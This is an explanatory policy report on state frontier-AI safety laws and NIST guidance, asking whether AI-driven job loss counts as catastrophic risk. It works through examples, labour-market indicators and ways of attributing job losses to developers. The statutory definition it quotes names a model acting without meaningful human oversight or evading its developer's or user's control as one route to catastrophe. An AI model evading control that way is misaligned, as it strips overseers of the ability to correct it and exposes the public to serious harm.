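California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the model for the other two laws. New York originally defined the harm differently but adopted California's definition when it amended its law in March 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as "virtually identical" to California's and New York's.

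The wording appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a harm that meets all of these conditions:

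- More than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries, or the cost of damaged and lost property exceeds $1 billion.
- The harm arises from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user.

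OpenAI uses the same figures in the compliance document it wrote partly for California.

The laws differ more in their timing and enforcement. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the history of the New York law, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the history of the Illinois law.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
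| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Mostly from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

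All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish a framework.

### Why lost wages do not count

Suppose that a bank dismisses 15,000 office workers on the same day because a frontier model can now do their work. If each of them eventually loses $84,000 in pay, as in the calculation for OpenAI's threshold, the total is

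15,000 × $84,000 = $1.26 billion.

That is more than the laws' $1 billion threshold, and the bank made a single announcement, so this is about the strongest case one could construct for including job loss.

Dismissal is not a death or an injury, so it is hard to fit into the kinds of harm that count. Research on earlier mass layoffs has found higher death rates among the people who lost their jobs, and a lawyer might argue that more than 50 of the 15,000 would die early as a result. But it would be hard to prove which deaths the dismissals caused, and most would come years later.

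The property clause probably does not cover lost future wages either. The laws define property only as "tangible or intangible property". Pay that a worker has already earned is probably property, but most American employees work "at will", meaning the employer can end the job at any time for almost any lawful reason, so their future pay is an expectation rather than something they own. All three laws also provide that a fall in the value of equity does not count as damage to property. The lack of a similar exception for wages is only weak evidence that the laws cover them, because future wages, unlike shares, are probably not property and so would not need one.

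Most job loss would also fail the single-incident requirement, which the bank's announcement might satisfy. If 3,000 firms each stop replacing five clerks who leave over four years, the same 15,000 jobs disappear without any incident. *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, from MultiState, describes a wider, earlier draft of SB 53 that covered damage from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A developer's campaign to sell office automation might be a course of conduct, although that draft also required a dangerous capability. Another draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, referred to damage to "rights in money or property", which comes slightly closer to covering wages. Neither phrase is in the final law.

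Even if a court accepted that future wages were property and that the announcement was an incident, the case would still fail because the loss has none of the causes the laws list. The model at the bank helps nobody to build a weapon, commits no crime and does exactly what its user wants. The workers might be equally short of money, at least for a while, if an unsupervised model instead stole $1.26 billion from the bank's payroll accounts. That would be a catastrophe under all three laws, because the loss is property, it comes from one incident, and the act would be theft if a person did it.

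The laws also exclude risks from the lawful activity of the federal government. This is an additional reason they would not cover a federal agency that lawfully replaced 15,000 of its staff with a frontier model.

### What the laws would do if job loss counted

None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk, even for biological weapons. A large developer must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, and the state's attorney general can seek a fine if the developer breaks its own framework. If legislators only added job loss to the definition of catastrophic risk, each developer would still choose its own limit.

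It is less clear what would happen if a developer voluntarily included a job-loss threshold in its published framework. The laws define a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so a judge might decide that the threshold was not legally part of the framework. A cautious lawyer would probably advise the developer to publish the threshold separately, where failing to follow it could not lead to a $1 million fine under these laws. This gives companies another small reason to keep economic research separate from their safety policies, as Anthropic does.

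Other provisions of the laws also leave out job displacement. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance with their frameworks, but the ban does not cover misleading forecasts of job losses. California and Illinois protect certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. These provisions would not protect an economist at an AI company who revealed an internal forecast that its next model would eliminate 300,000 jobs, although other whistleblower laws might.

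The narrow definition suits the laws' incident-reporting duty. A developer can report a cyberattack within 72 hours, but five years of unfilled vacancies offer no sensible point from which to count those hours. That is a poor reason to leave employment out of the other duties. A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and this could include an estimate of which occupations the model might affect, even if there is never an incident to report.

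The laws provide for regular review, which could lead to such a change. From January 2028, New York's new AI office will publish a yearly report that can recommend amendments to any part of the act, and the responsible agency in Illinois must do the same by January 2029. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to the definitions of a frontier model and the two classes of developer, but its review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

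California's law does mention the workforce, in a separate part on a proposed public computing cluster called CalCompute. Three of the 14 people planning the cluster must represent labour organisations whose members are affected, and the group's report must analyse the state's technology workforce. This part takes effect only if the legislature funds it, and it places no obligations on AI developers.

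### NIST leaves the tolerance to each organisation

All three states require large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks. Developers could use the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, for this purpose. It takes a much broader view of harm than the state laws, covering harm to individuals, groups, organisations, society and the environment. A diagram of examples lists damage to a person's economic opportunity alongside harm to civil liberties, rights and safety. Losing a job damages economic opportunity, and so does failing to get a first one. NIST also points out that the people a system harms are not always the people who use it. Those harmed could include workers replaced by software they never used.

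NIST released a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. It mentions labour markets as an example of an effect that goes beyond any single system, but job displacement is not among the twelve risks it discusses in detail.

In the framework's opening chapter, *Framing Risk* (2023), NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST says organisations should follow existing legal or industry limits and otherwise define a reasonable tolerance of their own. The definition fits fraud at a bank, where the bank bears most of the losses itself, better than it fits job automation, where the bank gets the savings and other people bear most of the losses.

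NIST says an organisation should stop developing and deploying a system that presents an unacceptable level of risk, for example because significant negative impacts are imminent or severe harms are occurring, until somebody can manage the risk sufficiently. Read literally, this might apply to a firm that plans to dismiss a third of its staff next month, since the impact on them is both negative and imminent. But the firm itself judges what is unacceptable, and it is unlikely to have planned the dismissals if it considered them unacceptable.

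The framework has no legal force, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says the agency is revising it. According to the introduction to the online edition, the White House instructed NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, a list that does not include economic opportunity.

### A developer and an employer use the framework

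NIST divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" means deciding who is responsible and which rules apply. "Map" means working out what a system is for, whom it could affect and how. "Measure" means testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them. An invented example shows how these functions could help when a system would replace staff. An insurer with 600 claims handlers is considering buying a developer's software that settles claims.

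The developer first makes one of its executives responsible for the product's effects on people who will never use it, and arranges to hear from some of them. While mapping, it records that the software is meant to settle routine claims without a person. It lists lower costs and faster payments as benefits and the loss of claims jobs as a harm, estimates how likely and how large each is, and documents how much harm it will tolerate. The framework allows it to set that tolerance at any number of lost jobs that customers consider commercially justified.

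To measure the risk, the developer needs what NIST calls a human baseline. It gives the same 5,000 old claims to the software and to experienced handlers, and finds that the software can settle 70% of the routine ones to the handlers' standard. NIST warns that such comparisons are difficult because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. The software might handle broken-window claims very well but be useless with a grieving customer, whom an experienced handler would recognise at once. The developer cannot measure how many handlers its customers will dismiss, so it records this as an unmeasured risk. NIST stresses that being unable to measure a risk does not make it low.

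The developer then decides whether to go ahead. If it does, it should tell customers about the risks that remain. For example, it might report that two insurers in a trial stopped hiring claims handlers within six months. That information would also be useful to a union, but the framework does not require the developer to share it with one.

The insurer has much better information. Its directors decide that they will accept no more than 100 compulsory dismissals in any year. In mapping the risk, its managers find that routine claims take up 60% of the handlers' time, so the software could do the work of

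600 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 252 people.

About 45 handlers leave every year anyway, and the insurer could move 60 to other departments. If it introduced the software all at once, the number of dismissals in the first year would be

252 − 45 − 60 = 147,

which exceeds the directors' limit. If it spread the change evenly over two years, 90 people would leave of their own accord, and there would be

252 − 90 − 60 = 102

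dismissals in total, or 51 a year. This is within the limit. The insurer therefore manages the risk by going more slowly, and it tracks dismissals and the progress of people in their new posts to check that its forecast was right.

The slower plan is a real improvement for the 45 additional people who can now leave when they want to. But claims handling loses 252 jobs under either plan. The slower plan replaces some dismissals with vacancies that the insurer never fills, and its figures leave out the people who would have applied for them. To limit job displacement as a whole, the directors would have needed to cap the number of posts cut.

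A rival insurer could set its tolerance at 300 dismissals a year, do the same analysis just as carefully, and dismiss all 147 people at once, and it would have followed the framework equally well. NIST gives companies a method for setting their own limits and checking whether they have kept to them. An employee or journalist who obtained the documents could at least see what the company expected and whether it had considered a slower plan. Since the framework is voluntary, neither insurer has to write the documents or show them to anybody.

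### The Berkeley profile and the White House accord

The Berkeley centre behind the proposed job-loss threshold has also published a risk-management profile that adapts NIST's functions for developers of general-purpose models. The centre is firmer than NIST about risk tolerance, asking organisations to set thresholds for unacceptable risk during the mapping stage and apply them when deciding whether to proceed. The profile doesn't specify how many lost jobs would be unacceptable, so it would give the insurer's directors little help in choosing between 100 and 300.

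The profile is more useful on the division of work. It assigns each task to whoever has the information and ability to do it, which generally means that developers examine the model and companies downstream deal with the risks of their own uses. In the insurance case, the developer would test how much of the work its software can do, and the insurer would forecast dismissals. Adding up the effects across the industry is harder to assign. If all 200 of a developer's insurance customers were cutting claims staff together, a dismissed handler would find it much harder to get another job in the industry. No single insurer could see this pattern, so the developer is better placed to add up the effects, provided that its customers agree to share their staffing figures.

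On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on the conduct of companies that build frontier models. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of the reported terms concerns employment. An auditor could check a company's forecasts of job loss if the company included them in its internal controls, but the reported terms give companies no reason to include them.

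### Rules for employers

American employers face fewer obstacles to replacing staff than the Chinese companies whose dismissals the courts overturned. Most American employees work at will, so a private employer does not usually have to show that automation made an employee's contract impossible to perform. Federal and state law require advance notice of large layoffs, and New York has used its notices to ask employers about AI.

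Since March 2025, New York employers filing a mass-layoff notice have had to state whether technological innovation or automation is a reason for the job cuts and, if so, which technology is involved. The rule requires only disclosure, and the answer does not affect how many people an employer may dismiss.

In press counts from early 2026, no company had yet answered yes. AI may have caused few large layoffs in New York by then, or companies may prefer not to admit it and can usually give another reason. A bank that cuts 400 jobs after a bad year, partly because it expects software to do some of the work, can truthfully call the cuts a restructuring. Because the answers fit both explanations, they are weak evidence that AI is not displacing anyone.

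The question also misses many cases because it appears only on notices of large layoffs. In New York, a layoff generally counts as large if it affects at least 250 full-time employees at a site, or at least 25 who make up a third of the full-time staff there. The insurer that dismissed 147 of its 600 claims handlers at once would meet neither threshold, so it would not have to file a notice or answer the question about automation. The 45 vacancies it left unfilled would also go unreported.

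A federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would provide much better information. Introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner in November 2025, it would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had dismissed because of AI, how many they had hired, how many they were retraining, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill. The insurer, if large enough to be covered, would report its 45 unfilled vacancies as well as the 147 dismissals. Like New York's question, the bill would require disclosure without limiting dismissals. It would also rely on employers' own accounts of why each job disappeared, so a company could still try to attribute dismissals caused by AI to a restructuring.

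California took a different approach in September 2026 with a law regulating the procedure when an AI system alone decides to fire someone. If software marks an insurance claims handler as unproductive because she spent weeks on one complicated case, the law can help her, since a person who reviews the decision may notice the mistake. It does much less for her if the insurer's directors decide to replace her department with software, because people made that decision and the law does not limit how many jobs they may cut.

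## A worked example: turning a tolerance for job loss into measurable indicators

None of the frameworks, laws and plans described so far has both a numerical limit on job loss and a way to check it. SaferAI, the research organisation that scored the twelve company frameworks, has a general method that could produce such a limit. An invented example shows what a regulator would have to measure. The data available in 2026 can show that something has changed for young office workers, but not whether a whole country has exceeded its limit.

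### From a tolerance to pairs of indicators

Under *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a developer starts by listing known risks, using sources such as the AI Risk Repository. The developer may leave out a risk only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. Job loss would be hard to leave out, because the Repository lists it and economists have not agreed that it is negligible. The framework's worked examples, however, mostly concern cyberattacks.

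The next step is to set a risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues prefer to express it as probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they accept a scenario with a numerical probability, such as a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

The developer then models the path to harm as a series of steps and estimates a probability or size for each. It can get these estimates from a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately and revise their answers after seeing the group's.

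Finally, the developer chooses two kinds of measurement and links them with an if-then rule. A *key risk indicator* signals how high the risk has become, and a *key control indicator* shows whether a safeguard works well enough. In a fictional example from the paper, if a model scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must secure the model to a specified level to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. Once the developer has set the tolerance and the risk threshold, the risk model determines how strong the control must be. If the developer cannot make the control that strong, it must pause development until it can.

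### A tolerance for 160 million workers

Suppose a government adopts this tolerance: in any year, there may be at most a 5% chance that more than 1% of the workforce loses work to AI and still lacks comparable work a year later. With a workforce of 160 million, roughly that of the United States, the limit is

160 million × 0.01 = 1.6 million people.

This tolerance and the estimates that follow from it are illustrative, not forecasts.

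Two terms in the wording need definitions before anyone can apply it. "Loses work" should cover lost openings as well as dismissals. "Comparable" might mean at least 90% of the old pay or, for a first job, 90% of the usual starting pay.

Even with these definitions, the tolerance permits more than it first appears to. If the yearly risk stays at 5% and the years are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a decade is

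1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

The tolerance would also allow AI to displace 1.5 million people every year, even if that outcome were certain. A second limit, perhaps on the five-year total, would rule this out.

The path to harm has four steps. Models become able to do most of the work in certain occupations, employers adopt them, those employers cut jobs, and the displaced workers fail to find comparable work. Suppose that 40 million people work in the affected occupations, that employers of 20% of them adopt the models within a year, that these employers cut a quarter of the jobs, and that half of the displaced workers still lack comparable work a year later:

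40 million × 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 1 million.

This is within the limit, but the tolerance applies to the worst 5% of cases, not the central estimate. If the other numbers stay the same, the total reaches 1.6 million when adoption reaches 32%. The government therefore needs to know whether there is more than a 5% chance of adoption above 32%.

Suppose forecasters expect 20% but see a 5% chance of more than 40%. The country is then outside its tolerance, and a control has to make up the difference. If better job placement left only 40% of displaced workers without comparable work, instead of 50%, adoption could reach 40% before the total hit the limit:

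40 million × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.40 = 1.6 million.

Under the resulting rule, if there is more than a 5% chance that adoption exceeds 32%, at least 60% of displaced workers would have to find comparable work within a year. The adoption condition is the key risk indicator, and the re-employment requirement is the key control indicator. A developer could also add its own control by limiting early access to the model.

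Job placement is a weaker control than those SaferAI has in mind, because nobody can measure how well a placement programme works until people have lost their jobs. A developer can test before release how easily users get around a model's refusals, but the government would have to rely on its record of placing workers after earlier layoffs.

### What models can do

Tests of professional work give the earliest warning. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American economic output. The tasks are based on work by experienced professionals, and the usual score is how often a model's output wins or ties against a professional's. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5*.

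The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete freelance projects to a standard that a paying client would accept. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 15.8%, while GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The highest score was 2.5% when the benchmark came out less than a year earlier.

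GPT-5.5 would therefore cross a regulator's 50% threshold on GDPval but fall far short of it on the Remote Labor Index. Part of the difference is the kind of work, since many of the freelance projects require specialised design software. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

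Neither score measures whether AI can do a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and relatively self-contained. A bookkeeper's job also includes less defined work, such as noticing that an invoice is missing and working out whom to ask about it.

These tests have the shortest delay, because a developer can publish results on the day it releases a model. But it can also stop publishing them. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports results for a version called GDPval-AA as Elo ratings, which rank models against each other. GPT-5.6 Sol's rating is 254 points above GPT-5.5's, which under the usual Elo formula means graders would prefer Sol's work about 81% of the time. The ratings do not measure how often either model matches a professional. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* include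 no GDPval score. A threshold written as a percentage of wins and ties would have become impossible to check within months, so an independent body would need to run the test.

The error has two main sources. A score of 15.8% means about 38 successes in 240 projects, so the 95% margin of sampling error is

1.96 × √(0.158 × 0.842 ÷ 240) = 4.6 percentage points.

The true rate for similar projects could plausibly be between 11% and 20%. Grading can introduce a larger error. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' figure. If the threshold were 15%, using the automated judge instead of human evaluators would have been enough to cross it.

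The Center also found that models were no less successful on the projects that took professionals longer. This is evidence against using hours of human labour as a general measure of which jobs are at risk, a use that Microsoft's autonomy thresholds might seem to allow.

### How employers use them

A firm may leave a capable model unused because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026) scored 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility and the consequences of failure. It capped the automation score of any activity whose failure could lead to serious litigation, and set the score to zero where failure could injure or kill someone. The idea is sensible, but the evidence is weak, because the scores came from four small open models and Gao and Huang chose the caps themselves. The study supports measuring adoption separately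 from capability, but it can't predict how much firms will adopt AI.

A useful risk indicator would be the share of workers in an occupation whose employers have handed tasks over to AI. The Anthropic Economic Index approximates this for Claude by separating automated use from use that assists a person. Its data lag by a few months, since Anthropic has published updates every three to six months. Its errors are harder to quantify because it leaves out other developers' models and counts conversations instead of workers.

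The distinction between automation and assistance seems to matter for employment. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) compared the Index with American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026 was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where automated use was one standard deviation higher. The difference was about 8 points with later releases of the Index. Assisting use had no reliable association with employment in this age group. This is a correlation, but it is a good reason to choose automated use over total use as the indicator.

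### What happens to employment

The payroll study is also the most detailed test of an employment indicator. The payroll company ADP supplied anonymised records for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the sample from January 2021 to June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could affect and divided them into five groups. They then compared young workers in the two most exposed groups with people of the same age in the other three.

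From November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the exposed occupations and rose about 10% in the rest. Had the exposed group kept pace, its employment would have stood at 110% of the starting level instead of 89%:

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19%.

The same measure had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The fall came from reduced hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs.

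The figures appear with little delay. The summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), came out on 12 August with data to June, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) updates the figures monthly on a public dashboard. But the invented tolerance counts people who still lack comparable work a year after losing a job. For someone who loses a job in December 2027, this can't be known until December 2028, when the model responsible may be several generations old.

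The main uncertainty about the 19% is how much of it AI caused. The paper presents its results as early indicators and does not claim to measure a causal effect. In a longer-running sample of firms, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth, with a standard error of 3.6 points. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points, with a standard error of 5.3. Something other than AI may therefore have reduced employment among educated young people, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But AI may be best at the knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

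The figure may also not hold for the whole country. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 2022 to 2024 was 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 5.5-point shortfall to a 1.1-point advantage. The payroll gap over the same period was 13.2 points. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but differ sharply on education, health and public administration. Part of the discrepancy may come from the survey's new population weights, since the gap in unweighted responses was 4.7 points.

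Other researchers have used different records:

- At the US Census Bureau, Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026) uses government data that cover employment by age and industry. Young workers in exposed industries are again the group that falls behind, mainly because fewer of them get hired, and exposure to interest rates explains little of it, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues report. The comparison is between industries, so it cannot separate a bank's junior analysts from its receptionists.
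- Hyman and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance claims in California. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the result as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among graduates in exposed work. If it holds up, the harm is not confined to hiring.
- In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements to compare occupations by both AI exposure and remote work. Allowing for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and the fall in junior hiring. One possible reason is that new staff are harder to train at a distance.

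The argument about remote work is plausible, but it explains little of the fall in the ADP data. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues added Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the 18-point gap shrank only to 15 points. Young workers also lost ground in exposed jobs that people cannot do from home. The findings probably differ because researchers used different data sets and because some identified junior staff by age and others by job title. The effects of remote work and generative AI are also hard to separate, because firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later.

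### The same data, with and without an alarm

A regulator would have to choose one of these measures in advance, and the choice largely determines whether job loss appears to exceed the tolerance. The alarm levels below are invented, but the readings come from Brynjolfsson and colleagues' data for November 2022 to June 2026.

| Indicator | Alarm level | Reading | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, all occupations and ages | Any fall | Up about 6% | No |
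| Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, all ages | Any fall | Up about 4% | No |
| Rate at which young workers leave the most exposed jobs | Any rise | Down | No |
| Shortfall for ages 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths | 10% | 19% | Yes |
| Gap between most and least exposed fifths, ages 22–25 | 10 points | 18 points | Yes |
| The same gap after allowing for education | 10 points | 9 points | No |

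The size of the fall also depends on the starting date. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, so the relative fall for young workers is about 30 points from the mid-2020 peak but only about 17 points from the 2018–19 level. It would exceed a 20-point threshold if measured from the peak, but not from the 2018–19 level.

The invented tolerance would not have been close to a breach. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the sample in November 2022. About 57% of them were in the exposed occupations. If the whole workforce had the same proportions, the 21-point difference in growth would represent

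160 million × 0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 1.4 million jobs.

Spread over 43 months, that is about 400,000 a year, or 0.25% of the workforce. This would be well under the 1% limit even if AI had caused the entire gap and none of those affected had found comparable work. The true number for this age group is probably lower, because exposed jobs make up a larger share of the ADP sample than of the national workforce. A regulator checking only the national limit would see no problem while one group of young people lost almost a fifth of its expected jobs.

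### False alarms

Small samples can set off an alarm when nothing has changed. Suppose a household survey usually finds 900 people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. Chance alone makes that number vary from year to year, and the standard error of the yearly change is roughly

√(1/900 + 1/900) = 4.7%.

An alarm set to go off at a 5% fall will do so in about 14% of years in which employment is stable. Raising the threshold to 10% cuts this to under 2%, but the alarm would then miss a real fall of 8% about two times in three. This trade-off is the practical difficulty with using the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found very noisy for narrow age and occupation groups.

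Watching many occupations separately makes false alarms more likely. If a regulator monitors 40 occupations, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect two a year. The chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%.

It could require stronger evidence from each occupation, or wait to see whether the fall persists, but either would delay the response to a real problem.

Payroll data largely avoid this problem because they cover well over 100,000 young people in exposed jobs. But a regulator could measure the change among ADP's clients very precisely and still be wrong about the country, because those clients are not a random sample of employers and some of the missing jobs may have moved to small firms that use another payroll service.

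### Why a national figure cannot be assigned to one developer

A developer needs to know how many of the displaced workers count against its limit. Suppose AI displaces 1.6 million workers in a year, and developers A, B and C have 50%, 30% and 20% of the market. C released the newest model at the start of the year, and economists estimate that the older models would have displaced 1.2 million workers without it. Each developer has a limit of 350,000 displaced workers.

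If a regulator divides the total by market share, A is responsible for 800,000 people, B for 480,000 and C for 320,000. Only A and B are over the limit. If the regulator instead assigns the increase to the newest model, C is responsible for 400,000 and the others for none. Only C is then over the limit, although the same number of people are out of work.

If job losses are attributed by market share, the parts add up to the total. But somebody must choose whether to measure share by revenue, users or the amount of text processed, and a cheap model could have a small share of revenue but a large share of text. Market share also doesn't distinguish between kinds of use. If A mainly sells an assistant for programmers while C sells software that replaces call centres, this method attributes to A most of the job losses that C's product causes.

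Counting only the job losses caused by the newest model fits a release decision better, because that decision depends on the difference one more model makes. But it requires estimating what would have happened without that model, which nobody can observe. Employers may also take two years to build a model into their systems, so this year's job losses may come from an older model. This method leaves out the 1.2 million people displaced by older models.

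Game theory offers a compromise, called the Shapley value, which averages each model's added effect over every order in which the models could have arrived. Suppose an older model alone would displace 1 million people, a newer one alone 1.2 million, and both together 1.3 million. If the older model comes first, it adds 1 million and the newer one 0.3 million. In the reverse order, the newer model adds 1.2 million and the older one 0.1 million. The averages are

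older model: (1.0 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.55 million

newer model: (0.3 + 1.2) ÷ 2 = 0.75 million.

These add up to the full 1.3 million, and neither developer can avoid responsibility by blaming the other. But the calculation needs even more estimates of things that never happened, and ten models can be ordered in more than three million ways.

SaferAI's approach to dividing risk does not solve this. Campos and colleagues compare a tolerance to a budget that a developer can allocate among capabilities such as coding. That suits cyberattacks, because each attack is a separate event that a particular model either helped with or did not. But job losses from different models combine into one national total.

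Researchers cannot even tell from current payroll data whether an employer that cut jobs was using AI, because ADP anonymises the firms and they cannot be matched with records of who adopted which model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the steepest fall in employment among exposed young workers in the states with the most Claude use per worker, but each state has thousands of employers and Claude has many rivals, so state figures do not identify which employers used AI.

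### A tolerance that current data could support

The national tolerance of 5% and 1.6 million people helps identify what to measure, but nobody could enforce it with the data available in 2026. Enforcement would require records that follow people from a job that AI eliminated to their next job, and enough past forecasts to check whether events that forecasters give a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time.

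A narrower tolerance is feasible if exceeding it leads to an investigation instead of a ban. For example, a government could decide that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations should not fall more than 10% behind that of their peers for two quarters in a row. To reduce false alarms, it could also require a second, independent source to show a fall.

On the evidence so far, the 19% payroll gap would exceed this limit, and Tucker's Census research would confirm it. If the government had instead chosen the American Community Survey as its second source and required a statistically clear result, the rule would not have triggered an alarm, because the survey's interval for 2022 to 2024 includes zero. The rule therefore needs to name both sources and the standard of proof beforehand.

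The investigators could then ask developers how much automated use there was in the occupations concerned, without having to work out each developer's share of the job losses. If employment had fallen while automated use stayed flat, they would have reason to look first at education, remote work or the wider economy. If automated use had risen as employment fell, they could ask the employers who had stopped hiring what their software now does.

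## Who should set a limit on job loss and who should act on it

Even with good measurements, somebody has to decide how much job loss is too much, and somebody has to respond when losses exceed that limit. AI experts assign most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers and governments, though some would hold employers responsible for lost jobs. OpenAI has proposed public support for workers that expands automatically once disruption passes a threshold. Alternatives include slowing the adoption of AI and requiring employers to find new work for the people they replace.

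### How 272 experts rated the risk

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 types of risk in the AI Risk Repository, using a three-round Delphi survey between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the subjects they claimed to know. Sixty-six claimed expertise in "inequality and unemployment", which also covers worse jobs and exploitative dependence on employers.

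The experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. On average, they put the chance of catastrophe at 11% for inequality and unemployment and 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, even if governments and companies took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Company frameworks leave out inequality and unemployment, although nearly all of them cover weapons and cyberattacks.

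The two percentages may describe very different outcomes, however. More than a million deaths counted as catastrophic, but so did a financial loss of more than $100 billion. One expert pointed out how easily unemployment could reach that amount. If a million software engineers earning $100,000 each lost a year's work, the loss would be

1,000,000 × $100,000 = $100 billion,

and this could happen in an economy that was flourishing overall. The 2.5 million office workers in the earlier example, who lose $210 billion, would also count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. They also warn that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do. The 11% is best read as a sign of serious concern, and it covers inequality as well as job loss.

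### Responsibility for the harm

For nearly all 24 risks, the experts gave the highest responsibility ratings to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked the experts for a single rating of it.

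For job loss, developers, employers and governments each have some, but not all, of these three qualities. Readers cannot tell from a single rating which quality an expert had in mind.

One expert on the panel argued that developers should not be held responsible for unemployment at all. In this expert's view, chatbot makers should not have to protect call-centre workers, just as solar-cell makers are not responsible for lost coal-mining jobs. The expert assigned that duty to the call-centre operators who replace or retrain the workers.

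The comparison between AI developers and solar manufacturers works well for individual dismissals, but less well for total job loss. A developer that hosts its own model can see which kinds of work customers are handing over to it, whereas a solar manufacturer has no special knowledge of which mines will close. It is reasonable to expect the developer to share that information, even if the employer or the state pays for the consequences.

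Saeri and colleagues also doubt that developers could solve the problem alone. They say risks such as unemployment persist because of market structure and the distribution of income, which safeguards on a model cannot change. The project's own account of its findings, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists labour protections among the measures that may be needed. The high ratings for developers are therefore weak evidence that developers should set a limit on job loss.

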